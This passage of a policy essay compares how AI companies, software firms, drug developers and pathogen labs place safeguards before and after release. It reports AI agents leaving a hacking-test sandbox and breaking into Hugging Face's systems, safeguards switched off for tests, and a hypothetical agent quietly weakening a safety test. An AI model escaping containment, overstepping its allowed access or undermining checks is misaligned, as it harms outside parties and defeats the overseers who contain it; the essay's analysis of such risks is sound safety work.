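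An internal failure can also become public when its victim discloses it. According to Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agent was its own. Press coverage followed at once, including Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), and OpenAI then put a great deal of time and effort into rebuilding its defences. OpenAI faced these public consequences even though the model chiefly responsible was for internal use only.

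Research on ordinary cyberattacks suggests how large that price can be. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed with attacks that outsiders discovered later (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Share values fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders found a hidden one.

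The same figures also support the original argument. The hidden attacks were more severe by other measures too, including the number and type of records stolen, so companies were keeping quiet about the worst ones. The study estimates that managers disclosed an attack once investors already saw about a 40% chance that it had happened. The 3.56% figure covers only the hidden attacks that somebody found. An attack that stays hidden doesn't lower the company's stock price, so the average penalty for hiding one must be below 3.56%.

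Internal AI failures probably stay hidden more easily than those of released models. Kwon and Casper note that a released model attracts user reports, independent research, press coverage and competitors' attention, while internal use creates none of these signals. A company can complain if an agent breaks into its systems, but nobody outside the developer would notice an agent quietly weakening a safety test.

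Even a public failure may not hurt a company for long. Gordon and colleagues found that major breaches often cut earnings for the year but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as the share price. However, the breaches often led to changes among senior executives. Executives may therefore have more to fear from a scandal than shareholders do, which could make internal security a higher priority than the financial damage alone would justify.

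Releasing a model doesn't guarantee good incentives either. Anderson and Moore describe a software market in which buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones, so vendors earned nothing extra for security and it made sense to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". AI customers may find it easier to notice some failures, since anyone can publish a jailbreak. But they would have trouble judging whether a model might deceive its user, so commercial pressure to address that kind of risk could be quite weak even at release.

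None of this justifies the imbalance. In the invented example, the company spends sensibly on the released model and too little on the internal one, only because somebody else would bear the losses from an internal failure.

### Safeguards slow research

Safeguards can reduce a model's capability, and security measures require money up front and slow the work down. Kwon and Casper write that a highly capable internal model might need development systems with no internet connection, special hardware to protect the weights, monitoring for insider threats, and checks on every hardware and software supplier. Meanwhile, the first company to get a powerful research model working gains an advantage that compounds, because the model speeds up work on its successor.

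Outside checks are also harder to fit in before release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that it may be infeasible to audit a model that its developer is still changing rapidly. Many developers have already paid to build outside evaluators into their release process, so each further check at that point is cheaper and looks like good value.

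Some tests, such as those that need helpful-only models, cannot work with every safeguard on. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it disabled certain safeguards during the hacking tests so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. Such tests also benefit the public, because the results help a company decide which safeguards a released model will need.

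A company can turn off refusals for a hacking test and leave its other safeguards on. Refusals affect the test score, but recording what the model does and raising an alarm if it leaves the sandbox should not, at least as long as the model stays inside. OpenAI concluded that guardrails it already used in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement after the event, and detection might have come too late to prevent the first intrusion. Still, OpenAI had already built the missing safeguard, and the needs of the test don't explain why it wasn't in place.

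The delay before harm appears is a better explanation. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including semiconductors, chemicals and cars, and found that managers under pressure to produce more tended to cut the time spent on maintenance and improvement. Output rose straight away because people had more hours for production. Later, machines wore out and faults built up. By then the organisation was further behind, so managers cut maintenance again.

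AI research could easily fall into the same pattern. A team that postpones a monitoring system can start its training run this week, and nothing bad happens unless an agent misbehaves. Then the next run is due, and the monitor is still unfinished. There is no comparable case study of an AI company, so this remains an analogy. However, OpenAI's two-week halt to some of Astra's training is a fair example of postponed safeguards causing a delay later.

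When a safeguard interferes with research, a company can therefore justify switching off that one safeguard for a small team running a specific test. A company that removes filters this way has more reason to isolate and monitor the test, since the model has lost one of its restraints.

### A launch has a date, an owner and a checklist

Before a launch, someone has to decide whether the model is ready, and others can prepare evidence for that decision. Internal use often begins without one. Kwon and Casper describe how a model may gradually go from an experiment to something the company relies on, as developers retrain it on the company's own code, connect it to other systems and make variants for different jobs. Each change looks minor, and none clearly marks the moment of deployment. Laws that attach duties to release give companies another reason to organise their safety work around the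 release date.

A launch also gives a safety team results it can count, such as how many jailbreaks the filters stopped or how often the model refused a dangerous request. It is much harder to count the break-ins that didn't happen because someone closed off a route out of a research cluster. *Superstitious Learning*, published by The Systems Thinker, explains that defects are usually easy to identify and quick to repair, while improving a process takes time and has uncertain results. Companies also tend to reward people who fix problems more than people who prevent them.

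After the 2005 explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel found that BP had concentrated on personal safety, meaning the prevention of injuries to individual workers, and had greatly improved its injury rates. It had not given the same emphasis to process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks from the plant itself. According to the panel's statement, as reported by CBS News, BP had taken the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The Department of Energy (2007) wrote in a safety advisory that relying on these rates had created a false sense of confidence. It added that BP gave its refinery managers a lot of discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety.

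The parallel with AI is inferred, but fairly close. A jailbreak rate measures how well a company controls its customers' use of a model, but it is almost no help in judging whether an agent in a training run can reach the internet. If managers see a low jailbreak rate every week and have no figure for agents' internet access, they may well believe that both are under control. Like a BP refinery manager, a research group that sets up its own test environments has freedom to act and perhaps no clear standard to meet.

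Having a launch checklist doesn't justify concentrating safeguards on release, because the company decides which activities have checklists. METR recommended in 2025 that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest, which would give internal use its own deadline for testing. Gomez and colleagues propose giving responsibility to an internal audit team that reports to the board and checks whether the company's controls work. The team could check the access controls, logs and monitors around the models, which change more slowly than the models do, so it wouldn't have to re-examine every new version. The proposal hasn't been tested in practice, and the team would need access to sensitive information while staying independent of the people it was checking.

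Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's period of restricted staff use for Astra show that companies can delay or limit internal use of a new model. But Anthropic's review missed the most worrying behaviour, so a launch-style check on the first day is not enough for a model whose uses and permissions keep growing, and someone has to remain responsible for it afterwards.

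## What software engineering assumes about test and production systems

Software companies also take the most care when a change reaches users, and experience supports this. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its published guidance on running large online services, reports that new code and changed settings trigger most of the company's incidents. AI companies release models through the same kind of service and probably adopted many of the same habits. Those habits depend on an assumption about test systems, and two well-documented attacks show how it can fail even for ordinary software.

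### From a developer's machine to every user

New code usually passes through several environments, which are separate sets of computers with their own data and permissions. Developers write and try out the code in a development environment, then run it in staging, a copy of the live service used for testing. Finally, they release it to production, the live service with real customers and data.

Staging doesn't catch everything, because a test environment never quite matches production and tests don't cover every situation. Many companies therefore start with a canary release, in which a small share of users gets the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. If the canary group has more errors than the rest, the company rolls those users back to the old version. Otherwise it widens the release in stages until everyone has the new version. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment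 Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that more than 80% of service releases at the food-delivery company CloudKitchens go through a canary, and they expect the practice to matter more as AI writes more of the code.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests an hour and normally fails on 0.1% of them. A faulty new version breaks another 1% of the requests it handles, and engineers need half an hour to notice the fault and roll back.

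| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled by the new version in half an hour | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Requests broken by the fault | 50,000 | 500 |
| Share of all requests broken by the fault | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Error rate across the whole service | 1.1% | 0.11% |

The canary cuts the harm by a factor of 100, because 1% of 1% is one in 10,000. But it also makes the fault harder to see, because the error rate across the whole service rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, which an engineer could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Google therefore recommends measuring the two versions separately. In this example, the canary group would have an error rate of 1.1% and the rest of the service 0.1%, a difference that software could detect and act on without waiting for a person.

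A canary is much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault breaks one request in a million and the canary group handles 100,000 requests an hour, the group will hit the fault about once every ten hours. The company would have to wait about 30 hours for a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once, and a single extra failure would not stand out from the 100 or so the group already has every hour.

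The comparison would also miss a flaw that the old and new versions share. *Canary Analysis Service* (2018), an article on Google's automated system for these checks, describes a test of whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether either is healthy.

A footnote in Google's chapter that matters more for AI limits the arithmetic to a service's availability, meaning whether requests succeed, and excludes incidents such as data leaks. A thousand failed page loads are about a thousand times as bad as one, but if one request in 10,000 exposes the whole customer database, the success of the rest hardly matters.

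### The assumption behind lighter protection

Companies often protect test systems less than production systems. More people can change a test system, its passwords may be weaker, and fewer events trigger alerts. This makes sense if the test system holds no real data, cannot reach real systems, and can fail without harming anyone. Developers often break things while experimenting, and requiring production-level approval for each experiment would slow them down for little benefit.

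SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used security standard, grades how well a company protects the process that turns source code into a finished program. The lowest of its *Build* levels has no requirements and is meant for development or test builds that developers create and run on the same machine.

Google's guidance includes a case where the assumption fails without any attacker. Engineers sometimes send artificial requests to a system to see how it handles them. If they do this to a billing system, it might contact credit card companies and charge real customers. They can leave out the dangerous steps, but then those steps go untested.

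The more closely a test environment resembles production, the more faults it will reveal, but the more likely it is to contain real data or a working connection to a live system. A copy that can do no harm may be too different from the live service to be very useful.

### Microsoft's forgotten test account

In late November 2023, a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence got into an old Microsoft test account by trying a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts. The account did not have multifactor authentication, so a password was enough to get in. By the time Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, the attackers had read email belonging to its senior leaders and its cybersecurity and legal staff (Microsoft, 2024). They seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

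In *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked how a test account could have access to executives' email, and why nobody had turned on two-factor authentication.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes how attackers used a test account to find an old test application that still had extensive permissions in the company's main corporate systems. They used that application to give their own applications access to staff mailboxes. The test account itself might have held nothing of value, but it led to an application that could reach real systems. Microsoft does not explain why a test application had those permissions.

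Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached source code or production systems. It later disclosed that they had accessed source code repositories and internal systems, as reported in ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

Microsoft added that its current policy would have required multifactor authentication if the same team had set up the account in 2024. So the company had a suitable rule, but it didn't cover this older account. Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems and internal processes, even where this disrupted the business. It also advised other companies to look for unused accounts that still have powerful permissions.

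The Microsoft case is evidence against assuming that a system is isolated because it is labeled "test". It is weaker evidence that test systems generally need the same protection as production systems, because a break-in to the test account might have been harmless if Microsoft had removed one application's permissions.

### SolarWinds and the build process

The attackers who compromised SolarWinds targeted its build environment, the computers that turn source code into the program a company ships. SolarWinds made Orion, which many large companies and US government agencies used to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the attackers first entered SolarWinds' development environment on 4 September 2019.

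SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes an October 2019 version of the company's Orion software with changes that appear to have tested whether attackers could insert code. From 20 February 2020, the attackers inserted a backdoor, a hidden way into the systems of customers who installed Orion. They removed their tools from SolarWinds' systems in June, and SolarWinds learned of the attack only on 12 December 2020, more than 15 months after the first suspicious activity.

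*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped with the investigation, explains why the developers noticed nothing. The attackers' tool waited for a build of Orion to start, swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, and put the original back when the build finished. Anyone who then read the source code would have found nothing wrong. The attackers also took care to avoid errors or warnings that might have alerted a developer.

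The attackers pursued only a few hundred customers further, according to SecurityWeek. To everyone else, the backdoored version presumably looked like an ordinary update. A canary release would probably not have stopped this attack, because it detects problems through a rise in errors, which the attackers had worked to avoid. Customer complaints didn't expose the backdoor either. SolarWinds had investigated two earlier support cases that it believes may have been connected with it, but didn't find the cause at the time.

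A compromised build system can do great harm even if it holds no customer data, because its output goes to customers. SolarWinds said its build process was common throughout the industry and worried that similar attacks might be under way elsewhere. The company had an interest in making its practices look normal, but other companies' later work on build security suggests that many of them shared the concern.

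### Trusting nothing because of where it is

Companies had traditionally guarded the edge of their network and trusted most requests that came from inside. Google had begun to abandon this design well before either attack. Osborn, Beyer and Saltonstall (2016) describe BeyondCorp, a system that treats Google's internal network as "completely untrusted", like the public internet. An employee in the office gets no extra access for being there. Access depends on who the person is, which device they are using and the state of that device. The system could, for example, let an employee with an out-of-date laptop see the office calendar but not the source code.

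This approach is called zero trust. NIST, the US standards agency, set out a general design for it in its publication SP 800-207. It has since worked with 24 collaborators on a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which companies can follow voluntarily.

Zero trust removes one reason for protecting test systems lightly, since a request from a test system is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company. But checking every request doesn't fix bad permissions. It would not by itself have stopped the old test application at Microsoft, because Microsoft had given the application the permissions it used. Someone also had to review whether the application still needed them.

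Switching to zero trust also takes a long time. Google (2019) reported that it took several years to get most of the basics in place, with support from senior management from early on. Poor records about staff and devices led to wrong decisions about access. A smaller company could probably buy much of this technology rather than build it, but it would still need accurate records.

### Rules for development and build environments

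NIST has a separate set of recommendations for software developers, the Secure Software Development Framework, or SP 800-218. The draft revision by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, tells companies to separate and protect every environment involved in development, including those for building and testing. Its suggestions include:

- multifactor authentication for each environment
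- network barriers between test systems and production, and between parts of the same test system
- internet access only where the work needs it
- regular checks of which environments trust each other
- continuous logging and monitoring.

Multifactor authentication would have made Microsoft's test account much harder to enter, and a check of trust between environments might have revealed the forgotten application. The draft also recommends reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same program. A company can build a program twice on separate machines and compare the results. At SolarWinds, this comparison would have exposed the swapped file unless the attackers had compromised both machines.

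SLSA has stricter requirements for the build itself.

| Build level | Main requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the program was built | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A build service with strong defences | Against tampering during the build |

Level 2 would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the build service would have signed an accurate record of a build whose source file the attackers had already swapped. Level 3 protects the build itself, where the swap happened, and SLSA recommends it for most software releases, but it is meant to defeat only most adversaries. According to SolarWinds, the US government believed that a foreign state was behind the attack, and a state has the resources to look for weaknesses that most criminals would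 miss.

Booth and colleagues add a practice for updates, which covers canaries, staged releases and rollback. So they treat careful release and protected development as parts of the same job. They advise companies to deal with security early because fixing a problem late generally takes more effort and money. This is a claim about efficiency, and they give no figures on how much software companies actually spend before and after production.

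The recommendations are voluntary, and the 2025 revision was slow to become final. Booth's *NIST SP 800-218 (SSDF) Update* gave a target of 31 March 2026, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, updated on 13 April, still listed the previous version as final. In the meantime, Kerman, Ogata and colleagues (2026) published a working example of the framework on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, as part of a project with 14 technology companies. The example should make the recommendations easier to apply, but it doesn't show how many companies follow them.

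The US government also relaxed its requirements in January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew a 2022 policy on how federal agencies obtained assurance that their suppliers developed software securely. Vought, the director of the White House budget office, called the policy's procedures "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now chooses its own approach, and may still use the government's standard form or NIST's framework. Software engineers agree fairly well on what a secure development environment looks like, but there is no general requirement to build one.

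### Staged release of AI models

Staged exposure carries over to AI models quite well. OpenAI's restricted staff use of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's partner access to Mythos Preview both worked rather like canary releases. Each company could look for problems while relatively few people were using the model, then widen or withdraw access depending on what it found.

The method needs some changes, though, starting with the length of each stage. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running a canary for at least as long as a single job takes. If an agent works on a task for three days, a one-day trial ends before the agent finishes. This could be one reason short checks miss bad behaviour in agents, but nobody has shown that it explains what Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed.

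AI companies usually give a new model to their own staff first, which is an odd choice because staff have privileged access. The small group limits the number of failures, but that access could make each one worse. Booth and colleagues suggest letting customers identify which of their systems are critical and which can safely receive early updates. A more careful staged release of a model would gradually widen its permissions as well as its number of users, perhaps starting with tasks that need only read access to unimportant code.

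The one-in-10,000 arithmetic is also less reassuring for an agent. Suppose one agent task in 10,000 ends in a break-in at another company, and full use of the model would mean 2 million tasks a day. A canary limited to 1% of that use would run 20,000 tasks a day and cause two break-ins on average, instead of 200. Two is still far too many, and rolling back to the previous model doesn't undo them. For harm on this scale, the company has to find the behaviour before the canary stage or prevent the agent from reaching other companies' systems at all.

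### When a model's test environment is harmless

The assumption about test systems holds for some AI tests. When a model answers a fixed set of questions without tools, its answers go into a file, and a bad answer harms nobody unless a person or another program acts on it. The company still has to protect the model's weights and any dangerous information in the file, but it has little reason to fear what the model will do during the test.

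The safety of testing a model with tools depends on what those tools can reach. Ordinary software in staging usually affects a real system only because somebody left a connection open, as in Google's billing example, or because an attacker found one, as at Microsoft. An agent can look for a connection itself, and may do so because it would help with the task. OpenAI's agents did this when they left a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. The sandbox for such a test has to contain the model as well as keep attackers out, which is closer to how laboratories handle dangerous microbes than to how most companies run a staging server.

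Training is more like building software than testing it, since whatever goes wrong can become part of the product. Like the SolarWinds backdoor, one planted through training data might cause no visible errors, and a staged release would be unlikely to reveal it. NIST has extended its framework with practices specific to AI model development. But protecting training from intruders and insiders doesn't stop a model from misusing tools the company has given it, so a training run with tools also needs limits on what the model can reach.

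Cutting every connection would make a test safer, but often less informative. A company that wants to know whether an agent can attack a well-defended network, or can be trusted with a week of real engineering work, needs a fairly realistic setting. It can build replicas with invented data and no route to the internet. These replicas cost money and won't match the real systems exactly, so the agent's first work on real systems still needs close monitoring and narrow permissions.

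## How drug development and infectious-disease laboratories divide their precautions

Drug regulators increase their scrutiny as more people take a new substance. Infectious-disease laboratories set their precautions by how dangerous the material is, whether or not anyone will sell a product made from it. Comparisons with AI often treat these two systems as one, although they require safeguards to begin at different stages.

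A company with a new prescription acne cream has to run large trials before it can sell it, but its chemists may need little more than gloves and a fume hood. A laboratory that studies the Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, needs the strictest containment, even if it never makes a product. A company that tests a Marburg vaccine on infected animals and then on people has to meet both sets of requirements.

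### From exploratory work to large trials

Drug development starts with exploratory work, in which chemists make compounds and try them on proteins, cells or animals to see whether any might be useful. If one looks promising, the company runs formal safety studies, mostly in animals. In the United States these studies must follow Good Laboratory Practice, the rules in Title 21, Part 58 of the federal regulations. Each study needs a written plan, a director responsible for it, inspections by a separate quality unit, and records that an inspector can check years later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the rules in the late 1970s after finding that some laboratories had run animal studies badly or falsified the results.

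The rules apply to experiments meant to determine a product's safety. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) leaves out "basic exploratory studies", which only look at whether a substance has any potential use or at its physical and chemical properties. This is sensible, because nobody takes a compound that fails at this stage, and if a compound succeeds, the company has to test it again under the full rules.

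Good Laboratory Practice therefore protects the reliability of the data and, through it, future patients. Separate workplace and environmental rules protect the chemist who might inhale the compound and the people who live near the laboratory. Those rules apply to exploratory work too, so its exemption from Good Laboratory Practice doesn't imply that early research is generally safe enough to leave unregulated.

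Before giving the drug to people, the company has to send the FDA an application under Part 312, with the animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. According to *General principles of the IND submission* (2011), a section of the same regulations, the FDA's main aims are to protect participants' safety and rights and, in the later phases, to help ensure that the evidence is good enough to judge the drug. Trials then grow larger, according to FDA figures.

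| Stage | People taking part | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | About 25–30% |
| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand | Not applicable |

On these figures, only about six of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The later trials also reveal side effects that the earlier ones were too small to show. If a drug harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 50 people has about a 5% chance of including even one such case, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

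Drug trials expose people to a new drug in stages, much like a canary release in software. But a company needs legal permission before the first volunteer takes the drug, often years before it can sell it. Drug development is therefore a poor precedent for leaving most safeguards until a product goes on sale.

The economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in 2016 that companies spent an average of $430 million on preclinical work and $965 million on trials for each approved drug, including the cost of drugs that failed. Preclinical work was therefore about 31% of the total. Its share rises to about 43% if the estimate includes the returns investors could have earned elsewhere, because companies spend the preclinical money earlier. These figures don't show how companies divide their spending on precautions, because they cover research of every kind, much of it aimed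 at finding a drug that works.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody from the German company TeGenero. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. TeGenero hoped it would mainly increase the T cells that restrain the immune system, which could help people with autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

According to Attarwala (2010), monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams of the drug TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit on the site of a London hospital, investigators gave six healthy volunteers 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of the monkeys' weekly dose. The FDA's standard method would have allowed a starting dose about 16 times what the volunteers received.

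All six men had a severe reaction within 90 minutes. Their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation, and the men were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, as *Cancer immunotherapy trials* recounts. All survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design.

The monkeys were a poor guide because their T cells differed from people's. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* traces the reaction to a group of experienced T cells that carry CD28 in humans but not in these monkeys. The drug could not bind to those cells in the monkeys, so even a huge dose did not cause the reaction. A later analysis found that the human dose, thought to be tiny, had occupied about 90% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. According to *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain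 bispecific antibody targeting glioma*, the first human dose of a drug that activates its target should typically occupy far less than 10% of receptors.

There had been some warning signs. Cytokine levels rose moderately in the monkeys, and TeGenero's briefing document for the trial mentioned that a dangerous cytokine release was possible. The investigators also left too little time between doses. By the time they gave the drug to the sixth man, the first was already ill. If they had waited a few hours after the first dose, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six.

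A British expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations in its interim report. One was that researchers running similar trials should give the first dose to a single person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before giving the drug to anyone else, Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported. The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first trials in humans in 2007. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, and the new version took effect in February 2018, according to a report on *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

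Drug developers also changed how they chose the first dose. The older method divides the highest dose that did no harm in animals by a safety factor. After TGN1412, developers adopted a method that starts from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans, as *Clinical development methodology for infusion-related reactions with monoclonal antibodies* explains. For the brain-tumour antibody in the glioma paper, the newer method gave a starting dose 1,040 times lower than the one calculated from the animal data with a tenfold safety factor.

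Waiting a few hours between volunteers would not catch every kind of harm. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Several animal species had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human dose, and a pilot study of 43 patients over two to four weeks showed no sign of liver damage at first. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The investigators took every patient off the drug, but seven more became severely ill. Five of those seven died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

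AI developers could make both mistakes. A sandbox may lack whatever would trigger a model's bad behaviour outside it, as the monkeys lacked the relevant receptor, in which case even many clean test runs would be weak evidence of safety. The fialuridine case is also a reason to distrust short reviews of agents that work on long tasks. The newer dosing method supports widening an agent's permissions gradually instead of starting with whatever seemed safe in the sandbox.

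### Biosafety levels and exposure bands

A microbiology laboratory takes precautions before there are any trials or customers. In the United States, it generally follows a government manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which describes four levels of containment.

| Biosafety level | Typical material | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing, lab coats, work on an open bench |
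| 2 | Microbes that cause disease but pose a moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | All open handling in cabinets, two sets of doors, air that flows inward |
| 4 | Microbes that often kill and have no available vaccine or treatment, such as the Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a separate zone or building, treatment of all air and waste |

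The biosafety level depends partly on the work. Growing a large quantity of a microbe, or spraying it into the air to study how animals inhale it, can require stricter containment than testing a patient's sample for the same microbe. But the number of people who might one day use a resulting product makes no difference, so even two scientists with a freezer of Marburg virus need level 4.

Drug companies use a similar system for their own chemicals. Toxicologists assign each compound to an exposure band based on how much of it a worker can safely breathe, and the band determines what equipment is used to handle it. In the five-band scheme of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the strictest band for dust covers compounds with a safe level of 10 micrograms or less per cubic metre of air. A chemist might handle such a compound through gloves built into a sealed box,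 even if the project is years from its first patient. So an exploratory study can be exempt from Good Laboratory Practice and still need some of the strictest physical precautions in the company.

New compounds often have almost no safety data, so many drug companies place them in a fairly strict band by default and relax the precautions if tests show that a compound is less potent than feared. This takes extra time and money for compounds that turn out to be harmless, but it protects workers before the test results are in.

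### The Lanzhou leak

Brucellosis is a bacterial disease that can cause months of fever and joint pain. People usually catch it from infected livestock or unpasteurised milk. In the summer of 2019, a plant in Lanzhou, China, that made brucellosis vaccine for animals treated its waste gas with expired disinfectant. Live bacteria escaped in the exhaust, and the wind carried them to people nearby.

The first known victims were staff and students at a veterinary research institute downwind, who tested positive late that year. The city's health commission had confirmed 3,245 infections by September 2020, and the total passed 10,000 by the end of the year. The commission reported no deaths. The authorities cancelled the plant's licences to make its brucellosis vaccines. China passed a general biosecurity law in October 2020, but legislators were already drafting it before the leak became public.

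The people infected had not used the vaccine, which was for animals. More trials or a stricter approval process would not have protected them, but fresh disinfectant and a monitor on the exhaust might have.

The case is an imperfect parallel for AI because the plant already had a product on the market. It shows that production can harm people who never use the product, but not that harm can occur before any release. Better evidence of harm before release is a 2004 escape of the SARS virus from a virology institute in Beijing, which was studying the virus rather than preparing it for sale. Researchers there caught the virus and the outbreak spread to people outside, with nine cases in all and one death, that of a researcher's mother.

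### US rules on dangerous pathogen research

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July, banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in at least one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. These include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct one.

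The ban covers research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes, even if the scientists do not intend it. Research that only might do so can still receive federal money, but a new independent body must first review it and confirm that it falls outside the ban. If funded work later looks as though it may meet the definition, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their proposals fall outside the policy.

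The policy replaced rules from 2024 and defined the research it covers by risk rather than by a list. A list is easy to apply, since a microbe is either on it or not, but it can miss something new. A definition based on risk can cover microbes that nobody has made yet, but it requires more judgement and leads to more disagreement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worry that the vague wording could make the rules less clear. Other critics object to the restrictions themselves, including infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), who warned that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

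The policy works mainly through funding. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must also look for dangerous research in its privately funded projects and report it every year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all such research. The policy does not cover most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, but it applies once a scientist proposes to make one.

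The new system is still being built. The government gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and institutions until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. An earlier suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous stays in force until the agencies have their guidance and review procedures in place.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is revising its more general laboratory safety rules at the same time. Its current guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause disease, while reducing paperwork for low-risk studies. It would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. The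 public comment period closed on 19 October.

The draft would require more reporting where the hazard is greater. According to NIH's table of the proposed changes (2026), institutions would have to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including a possible exposure that made nobody ill. At lower levels, they would have to report infections acquired in the laboratory, any escape that could endanger the community, and some other level 2 incidents. A near miss in a level 4 laboratory would therefore have to be reported even if it put nobody outside the building at risk.

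### Testing METR's analogy

In its January 2025 article, METR compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers, it wrote, must take strong security measures long before deployment. It argued that AI developers should have to do the same for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. The comparison is with containment rather than drug approval, and METR grouped clinical trials for medical devices separately, with car crash tests.

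The analogy holds on the most important point, that harm can reach outsiders before a release or without one. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the company was not a user of the model, just as the students in Lanzhou were not users of the vaccine. Containment based on hazard would have applied to that test, whereas a system based only on the number of users would have treated it as nearly harmless.

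METR's description somewhat oversimplifies the pathogen rules. US law imposes security requirements on anyone who holds certain listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work. Beyond that list, many requirements are conditions of public funding. Most AI companies are private, so copying the funding conditions would leave out much of the industry.

A more serious difference is how people learn about the hazard. Scientists know from repeated outbreaks that the Marburg virus is deadly, so a laboratory can choose the right containment before the sample arrives. A new AI model has no such history. OpenAI needed early tests of GPT-6 Astra to recognise that its hacking ability might be Critical. A developer may have to run such tests with some safeguards off, and it has to contain the model before it knows how much containment the model needs.

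Biologists face a similar problem, because a scientist who alters a virus may create something with no history of outbreaks. In its request for comment, NIH asked whether the traditional risk groups are still a useful starting point for modified microbes. The July policy relies on forecasts. Research has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists must then keep reassessing the work as it proceeds.

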